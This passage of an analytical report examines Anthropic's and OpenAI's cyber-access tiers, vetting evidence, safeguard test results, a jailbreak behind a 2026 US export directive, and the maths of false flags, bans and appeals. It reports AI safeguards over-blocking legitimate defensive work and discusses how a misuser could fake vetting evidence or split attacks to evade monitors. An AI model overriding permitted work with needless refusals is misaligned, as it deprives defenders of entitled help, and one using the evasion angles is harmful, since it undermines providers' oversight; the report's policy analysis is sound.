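
An organisation that applies for a higher tier gets any lower one it qualifies for while it waits. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, damage in the physical world, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

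The user limits reduce the damage if Anthropic admits the wrong organisation, but they can also cut off users who have misused nothing. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator takes up a seat, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. An administrator who adds a 76th person to a Red Team group can therefore cut off the other 75 in the middle of a test. The console shows how many seats are in use, so this is easy to avoid.

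Glasswing's results are the main argument for wider access. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders Through Cyber* (2026) adds that the figures came from only 33 reports and that organisations classified their findings in different ways. The total is still large enough to suggest that defenders gain a lot from these models. But the results don't show how well Anthropic can vet strangers, because Glasswing's partners were a small, selected group.

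Anthropic also tested how the tiers affect attacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the test, in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten multistage cyber operations:

- Without the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt.
- Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded.
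- Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

The blocks under Defense Access are mostly the intended result, since that tier isn't meant for attacks. The four successes are less reassuring, because if every attempt had the same independent 8% chance of success, a misuser who tried 12 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic could also notice the blocked attacks, so the tier depends on someone acting on them.

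Under Red Team Access, the model did as well as it does without safeguards, when it succeeds 67.6% of the time. The classifiers no longer stop a misuser in this tier from carrying out operations like these, so Anthropic has to rely on vetting and monitoring. The test also doesn't measure how often each tier blocks work it is meant to permit, which is the figure defenders most need.

### The US government's part in Specialized Access

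Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". It doesn't explain what the government contributes or whether the government can veto an applicant. Organisations that were already in Glasswing move into this tier without new approval for the models they use.

The arrangement is easy to defend for tests on power grids and flight systems, because a government may know things about an applicant that Anthropic can't find out. It is more awkward for a European grid operator, whose access to a testing tool now depends partly on a foreign government. Anthropic says it is working with US officials to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

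Some applicants may be unable to qualify for any tier, however good their evidence. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable but unrelated to the applicant's conduct. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the security industry, so a firm that is refused can also lose business.

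### Which evidence could a misuser fake?

Evidence distinguishes defenders from misusers only if misusers find it harder to produce. If both find it equally hard, asking for it only reduces the number of applicants.

Certifications such as OSCP, which testers earn by showing that they can break into computers, are evidence of ability but almost no evidence of intent, since a skilled attacker can pass the same exam. Requiring one does keep out unskilled attackers, who may well gain the most from a capable model, and a certificate ties its holder to a real name.

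Credited vulnerability reports are better evidence. CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, can credit whoever found a flaw. A flaw that nobody else knows about is valuable to an attacker, who gives up most of that value by reporting it. He could still report a minor one, and AI is making those easier to find. Anthropic's generally available models will search a user's own source code for vulnerabilities without verifying the user. A testing firm needs only one recent CVE credit for Red Team Access, so a misuser might decide that access is worth giving up a minor flaw. A record of serious reports over several years would be much harder to manufacture.

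Testing firms without a CVE credit, an industry accreditation or a similar proof have to supply all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old;
- public information about their testing services;
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications; and
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

A misuser can meet the one-year requirement by registering a company and waiting, or by buying an existing one. Three experienced testers who have just left a large firm to start their own would still have to wait out the year. A consultant who works alone can't meet the two-tester rule. She may have several CVE credits, but Anthropic wants this evidence in the firm's name, so credits in her own name might not count. She could still apply as an individual for Defense Access, but that doesn't cover her penetration testing work.

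In-house red teams must instead provide proof of a wider security programme, such as an ISO 27001 certificate (an audited standard for managing information security) or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. A criminal front company would struggle to fake either, but a small charity with one excellent tester would also struggle to obtain them, because audits and bounties cost money.

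Background checks provide limited assurance. The organisation itself attests that it carries them out, so a front company can lie. An honest company's checks may reveal an employee's past convictions, but not what she intends to do.

Authorisation is the most relevant fact, but Anthropic has the weakest evidence for it. In-house and government teams only have to confirm that someone with authority approves each test. A small firm's contract or report can show only that one past client agreed to one past test, and a redacted document is fairly easy to alter. Anthropic could ask system owners to confirm each engagement, perhaps by placing an agreed file on the server, but that would slow the work and reveal who the clients are.

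The requirements work better together than separately, because a fraudulent applicant would have to invent a firm with a history, two certified staff, a client who can be reached by telephone and a working security programme. That takes a lot of work, and one inconsistency might expose the fraud. This should deter most opportunists. It does little to stop a dishonest employee of a real testing company, because most of the evidence concerns her employer and is true.

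### What users give up for access

The original programme was free to join, but it takes effort and participants give up some privacy. Anthropic retains their data and, by default, requires that its staff can review automated safety flags. Some organisations are exempt from retention, but only for internal work, so a testing firm can't rely on the exemption to protect its clients' data. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which would partly address this privacy concern.

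The security requirements become stricter with each tier:

- Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password, and new API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 the login method must resist phishing, and Anthropic will no longer allow static or long-lived keys.
- Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant logins. It also requires accounts on the company's own domain, devices under the company's control, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks.
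- Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

The December change deals with leaked API keys, which stricter logins don't protect against. A key that expires after seven days still gives a thief up to a week to use it. Anthropic recommends that customers replace the keys with short-lived credentials that software uses to prove its identity. This is a sensible precaution for a bank, but a small open-source project may have nobody with the time to set it up.

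An organisation's tier covers work on its own systems and bug bounty research that it does independently. Work for customers needs separate approval. To test a customer's systems, a firm must register that service, name a company officer who takes responsibility for it, and give the customer only finished results that its staff have reviewed. A firm that serves customers without this approval can be removed from the programme.

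A penetration tester could therefore hold Red Team Access, have her client's written consent, and still break Anthropic's rules. Testing firms work mostly for clients, so some testers will probably miss the extra step because they assume their tier covers client work. But she can find out beforehand exactly what she has to do, whereas under OpenAI's rules a firm in her position has to guess. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

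### How much Anthropic promises

Anthropic's sole-discretion clause now refers to activity that violates its policies. An earlier October version of the page said only "We may review, narrow, or withdraw a grant." The added condition is a small improvement because it suggests that users who follow the policies should keep their access. But Anthropic alone decides whether someone has violated them, and it doesn't promise a warning, a reason or a hearing before it acts.

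When Anthropic introduced the tiers, it let existing members keep their access to older models under the terms they already had, including the old security requirements.

Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. This short wait helps someone who applied from the wrong account, but reapplying doesn't help a defender whose reviewer mistakenly rejected sufficient evidence. In July, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applications and offered a form for reports and appeals. The current programme page mentions only reapplying, and doesn't make clear whether people whose access Anthropic has withdrawn can do so.

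Anthropic warns that even approved users may meet refusals on permitted work while it refines the safeguards. When it expanded Glasswing, the company acknowledged that making safeguards both strong and precise is "a major challenge" in cybersecurity. The safeguards may also allow too much, since one user has reported that prohibited output was still possible after approval.

Practitioners have complained about blocked defensive work since before the tiers existed. In June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) cited many users' complaints that the safeguards on its Fable 5 model were too broad as a sign of the safeguards' strength. This is poor evidence of strength, because a classifier that blocked security requests at random would provoke the same complaints. The complaints more strongly suggest false positives, although nobody outside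 the company can tell how many.

Anthropic later relaxed the defaults. SecurityWeek reported that the company expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, while still blocking penetration testing, exploit generation and searches for flaws in compiled programs. Defenders should therefore be interrupted less often, but the figure doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones.

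The programme is therefore a loosened safeguard with a published list of permitted work. A true safe harbour would also promise that testers who keep to that list and have the owner's consent won't lose their accounts for that work. Anthropic is quite close to being able to promise this, since it already requires users to accept human review of flags. It could commit to having a person review a flagged test, and ask to see the owner's consent, before it withdraws access. For the most dangerous requests, it could suspend access first and review the case within a day or two. A misuser with forged consent would gain some time, but Anthropic could still block individual requests while it checked.

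### The US restriction on Claude Fable 5

A provider may be unable to keep its promises even if it wants to. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which gave the public Mythos-class abilities with strong safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, a closely related version with some safeguards lifted, to a smaller group. Three days later, Anthropic received a US export control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it couldn't quickly sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality.

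The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which it described as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. That request closely resembles OpenAI's example of an ambiguous request, "find vulnerabilities in my code". Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

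Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about jailbreaks. Former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos told Reuters that Anthropic and the third party that raised the issue disagreed about how serious it was, according to TechCentral's *US scored 'own goal' with ban on top Anthropic model*.

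Stamos organised an open letter of protest, which he and other security professionals sent that Sunday. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI* that more than 100 people, including staff at Adobe and Nvidia, signed it and asked the government to lift the controls and assess AI risks through an open, scientific process. Fortune (2026) named the security researcher Katie Moussouris among the signatories and quoted their warning that it was dangerous to take the best capabilities away from defenders while adversaries were advancing.

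There is some tension in the letter, because the signatories also argued that rivals such as China's Kimi 2.7 were about as good as Anthropic's models at finding and exploiting flaws. If so, the restriction did little to stop attackers, but defenders could have switched to the rivals too. The argument is stronger if switching is harder for defenders, which is plausible because a bank may not be free to run its code through a Chinese model, while attackers won't care whose model they use.

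There is decent evidence that losing access could hurt defenders. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in a single version of its Firefox browser. The older Opus 4.6 had helped find 22 in an earlier version. The two searches may have differed in scale, so the numbers don't measure how much better Mythos was. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, told Stokel-Walker that the government's real goal had been to block everyone, including Americans, and that export controls were simply the legal tool it used.

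The government then restored access in stages, first letting Anthropic return Mythos 5 to around 100 US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked closely with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

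For users, the directive was worse than an ordinary sanction in one respect, because they could not have avoided it. In the inequality for threats, it raised the chance of losing access after complying, but it may not have raised the chance of punishment for misuse. The directive did not affect the original Cyber Verification Program because that program covered only Opus and Sonnet models. All three of the new tiers include Mythos models, so a similar order would now interrupt work that Anthropic has approved.

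Anthropic can't promise that this won't happen again, but it could promise, for example, that approved users will keep equivalent access on any model an order doesn't cover, and that it won't count such an interruption against them. Being known to the government might also help users regain access sooner, since the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were ones the government trusted. This wouldn't help defenders outside the United States, whom the directive targeted by nationality.

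The settlement may also have made Anthropic's honest mistakes harder to undo. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed "to inform the US government of any malicious activity", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US lifts* (2026). If Anthropic mistakes an authorised test for an attack, it can restore the tester's access, but it can't take back a report it has already made to the government.

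## Automated flags, account bans and appeals

A developer who has never applied to Daybreak or the Cyber Verification Program can still set off the hacking monitors. The response is automated, and a person may not review her case until she appeals.

### A flagged request in Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, had two layers of protection. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as one to steal passwords, and classifiers detected traffic that looked high-risk and rerouted it to GPT-5.2, a weaker model. Users could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity, and could report mistaken rerouting with a feedback command.

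At first, only a test version of Codex's command-line tool notified users of the switch, although request logs also showed which model had answered. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), one user describes turning on logging after Codex suddenly felt slower and different on 12 February, and seeing that GPT-5.2 was answering. A later commenter in the thread seems to say that the rerouting came back even after verification. These individual experiences don't show how common the problem was.

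Rerouting users to a weaker model than the one they chose, without telling them, is a poor sanction. It can't deter misusers who don't know about it, and it can mislead defenders, who may ship their code because the weaker model found nothing wrong with it.

That month, some users also reported that a bug at OpenAI had wrongly flagged people for cyber abuse, and that the company had fixed it. In its explanation of the rerouting, OpenAI acknowledges that the monitors can flag work unrelated to security, but it doesn't mention a bug or give an error rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell which wrong flags came from a bug and which came from ordinary misjudgement.

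OpenAI has only partly carried out its plan to check individual requests instead of whole accounts, and its rules for the API differ from those for Codex.

| | Codex, February 2026 | Codex, June 2026 | API models rated High or Critical for cyber, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Sends risky traffic to GPT-5.2 | Holds the answer for an extra check, then shows or withholds it | Withdraws access to the model for a time |
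| What it applies to | Traffic from the affected account | One request or, after a run of risky ones, every request to certain models | One end user or a whole organisation |
| What the user sees | A notice in some versions | A notice, with an optional retry on a weaker model | An error code |
| How it ends | The user joins trusted access | It lapses once recent activity no longer looks risky | After seven days, or sooner through support |

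The June rules include an important improvement, OpenAI's promise that Codex would not silently switch models when it offered the retry. They are still hard to plan around because the account-level checks have no fixed length, and new activity that looks risky extends them. Clicking thumbs-down on a blocked answer sends OpenAI feedback but does not lift the checks. By the time OpenAI published a later edition, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the same kind of check also covered ChatGPT.

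Account-level checks are hardest on people who do a lot of security work. In a hypothetical example, a defender sends 200 requests a week and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. If the mistakes are independent, she has an 87% chance of at least one wrong flag each week, so a system that restricted accounts after a single flag would soon restrict nearly everyone like her. If it waited for five flags in a week, her weekly risk would fall to about 5%, but she would still have about a 50% chance of reaching that threshold within three months. Because her requests resemble one another, the mistakes would probably cluster, which would raise her risk of reaching five in a week. With request-level checks, she would lose only about two answers a week.

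Account-level checks can catch an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces, which is the argument for keeping some of them. They could do less harm to defenders if a run of flags led to closer checks only on the user's further security requests and did not affect the rest of their work.

### Suspensions that OpenAI made by mistake

Clearer evidence of a mistake came on 5 June 2026, when OpenAI announced that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", according to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status updates. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) records that OpenAI restored the accounts and emailed their owners in under three hours. OpenAI didn't say in the updates how many people lost access, or that cyber flags were the cause.

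A fast reversal of mistaken bans may not reach everyone affected. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, complained of appealing immediately and being rejected, while people who waited got their accounts back. A support agent on OpenAI's forum disputed this, saying that the ban came a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed the case by hand. The agent also dated the mass suspension to July, apparently by mistake. Outsiders can't tell whether this ban was wrong.

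Support said that once OpenAI has sent a final decision on an appeal, support can't reverse it or start a second review. This rule matters whoever is right. If a fault leads to a wrong ban and the reviewer relies on the same faulty information, a user who appeals promptly could end up worse off than one who does nothing. OpenAI could avoid this by reopening decisions whenever it discovers a fault that may have affected them. This would help misusers very little, because they can't cause OpenAI to discover a fault.

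OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for companies that build on its API, says that OpenAI may block an individual end user of a company's product over suspicious biology or chemistry requests. It also says that OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so OpenAI could not lift the block even if it and the company agreed that it was a mistake.

### Why most flags can be wrong

An accurate monitor can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because misusers are rare. A hypothetical service has one million users, of whom 1,000 (0.1%) are misusers. Its monitor catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones.

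In general, if *p* is the share of users who are misusers, *t* the share of misusers whom the monitor catches and *f* the share of other users whom it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In this example, about 8% of flagged users are misusers. Catching every misuser would raise that share only to about 9%, but cutting the false positive rate, *f*, to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

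Wrong flags won't be spread evenly across users. Suppose 10,000 of the million users are security professionals and the monitor flags half of them. They would receive about 5,000 of the 9,990 wrong flags, although they are only 1% of users. The error rate can therefore be 1% on average but 50% among the people the provider most wants to keep.

Now suppose every flag gets a second check before anyone loses an account. This check confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones.

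| Stage | Misusers | Good-faith users | Share who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Banned after the second check | 810 | 500 | 62% |

The second check spares nearly 9,500 good-faith users and lets 90 more misusers through. More than a third of the bans are still wrong, which is a good reason to allow appeals as well.

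A second check works only if it adds information. A reviewer who sees only the flagged text faces the same ambiguity as the classifier. If she confirmed half of the wrong flags instead of 5%, only 14% of the bans would be correct. Asking the user to show that the system's owner consented would help much more than rereading the prompt.

A second model may also repeat the first one's mistakes. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), its classifiers are Claude models with special prompts or extra training, and several can run at once, each detecting a different kind of harm. Their errors add up, so ten independent classifiers that each wrongly flagged 0.1% of good-faith users would together wrongly flag about 1%.

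### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. The series begins with *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages below are calculated from its rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Appeals that succeeded | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
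| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. This may be because Anthropic made more mistakes while banning so many more accounts, because its reviewers became more generous, or because more of the new bans were easy to correct, but the totals don't show which.

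The ban figures also combine very different offences. Anthropic's August 2025 edition mentioned only breaches of its Usage Policy, while the January 2026 edition added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. Someone banned for connecting from an unsupported country may have done nothing anyone would call misuse. Such bans could account for some of the increase.

It is tempting to read either the 10.6% or the 0.37% as Anthropic's false-positive rate, but neither is. The invented service shows why. Suppose that half of its 500 wrongly banned users appeal and 80% of them win, while a fifth of the 810 misusers appeal and 5% of them win. The service would then have these four figures:

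- 50% of appeals succeed.
- The service overturns 16% of its bans.
- 38% of its bans were wrong in the first place.
- It wrongly banned 0.05% of its good-faith users.

A company's appeal data show only the first two. Good-faith users decide whether to stay based on the last one (*qG* in the earlier penalty model), which can't be calculated from bans and appeals alone.

Too few people appeal for the published figures to show how many bans were wrong. In the first half of 2026, nobody appealed about 96% of bans. If all of those bans were correct and reviewers made no mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If they were wrong as often as the bans that people appealed, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million. Innocent people have more reason to appeal than people caught breaking the rules, which suggests the lower figure is closer. But some innocent people will open another account or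 switch to a competitor because that is easier than appealing. Reviewers also reject some valid appeals and accept some false ones.

Anthropic could get a much better estimate by having experienced staff or outsiders re-examine a random sample of bans. If they found that 50 out of 1,000 were wrong, the true share of wrong bans would probably be between about 3.6% and 6.4%, assuming the reviewers judged correctly. Security workers would learn far more from a separate sample of bans for cyber misuse than they do from the overall total.

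### Banned users who return and cases that go to the authorities

The ban totals count accounts, not people. One spammer who opens 50 accounts and loses them all adds 50 to the total, so a rise in bans might mean that Anthropic is stopping more misusers or that the same ones keep coming back. To see whether bans work, we would need to know how many banned people returned, how quickly, and what they did between bans.

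OpenAI warns in its guide for API customers that its blocks are effective only if customers stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Since it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the company has also used intelligence about attackers to guide its investigations, as it explained at the time. This means looking for the people behind the accounts, which should work better against an organised group than closing accounts one by one.

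A report to the authorities can affect someone who doesn't care about losing an account, but a mistaken report does more harm than any other mistaken sanction. OpenAI notifies the police about imminent and credible threats of violence only after a deeper investigation, in which it assesses the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company keeps its criteria flexible because a person planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a conversation. This flexibility makes sense for a rare and deadly danger, but it makes it harder for users to predict what might lead to a report.

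Reports of child sexual abuse material often have a firmer basis than reports of cyber misuse. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from matching uploaded files against a database of known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. A match with a known illegal image is strong evidence by itself. An automated cyber flag is a much weaker basis for a report, because the same exploit can be legal on one server and a crime on another, depending on whether the user has permission. A provider should therefore at least ask the user about permission before reporting, unless an attack seems to be under way.

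### Complaints under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates how online services moderate what their users post and do, gives some users legal rights when a service suspends their account. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give clear and specific reasons when they suspend an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms. Article 20 requires online platforms to hear complaints about such decisions and bars them from using automated systems alone to decide those complaints. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an outside settlement body.

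These duties may not cover the users most relevant to this report. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search feature, the catalogue of customised versions called GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora, but not Codex or the API. Anthropic says that only some aspects of Claude.ai, its consumer service, fall within the Act. If OpenAI bans a European tester over her work in Codex, she may also lose access to ChatGPT through the same account, and it is unclear whether her right to complain about losing ChatGPT would cover the decision about Codex.

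The Act also places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Anthropic calculated that it was well below that threshold in the six months to October 2025.

The Act also requires providers to publish data on their moderation. OpenAI counts warnings in the same category as suspensions of its service, so readers can't tell from that total how many people lost access. It also counts two actions against one piece of content separately.

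### Reasons, gentler penalties and human review

Providers can limit the harm from wrong flags by making the first response mild. OpenAI's *Safety checks* calls a delay its "initial, lower-consequence intervention", in which the answer waits while the system runs more checks. If each of the 9,990 wrong flags in the example caused a one-minute delay, good-faith users would lose about 170 hours of access in total, compared with about 190 years if each caused a seven-day suspension. The mild response is better when most flags are wrong, but it does little to deter a patient attacker, so heavier penalties are still useful where the evidence is stronger.

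Human review can supply some of that evidence, but a provider can't afford to review every case. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 11.4 million of Anthropic's bans would have taken 1.9 million hours, or six months' work for roughly 2,000 people. Reviewing only the 398,000 appeals would have taken about 75 people the same six months. A provider may well be able to afford to review cyber cases before a ban if they are a small part of the total, and defenders would gain more from this than most other users.

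OpenAI's API rules seem to provide for human review for the wrong kind of suspension. OpenAI may suspend a single end user "after human review and warnings", but the rules mention neither for the suspension of a whole organisation that hasn't given its users separate identifiers. The risk of such a suspension encourages organisations to use identifiers, but it should get more careful review than the suspension of a single user because it can harm more innocent people.

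Users also want to know why they were flagged. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, horiyuko157 reported using Codex only for ordinary web pages and asked which request had triggered the warning, which policy it had broken and whether a manual review could remove the warning. The support agent explained how to appeal but warned that details of the detection might not be available. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the warning was a mistake, but if it was, the user had to contest it without knowing which request had triggered it.

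Providers withhold details about bans because attackers can use them to adapt, but some details are much riskier to disclose than others. Naming the policy behind a ban tells an attacker almost nothing, because he already knows that he was trying to break into a server. It helps an innocent user far more, since she may have no idea why she was banned. The date of the activity is nearly as safe to disclose. Providers do need to protect the detection method and its thresholds, but a user rarely needs these to show that she had permission for a security test.

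Appeals are hardest to handle when identifying the flagged request would reveal how it was detected. The provider could then show the evidence to an independent reviewer who keeps it confidential, and ask the user to explain all her security work from that period. An honest tester with a contract and a record of her work could do that fairly easily, while an attacker would have to invent an explanation for everything without knowing which part the reviewer was checking.
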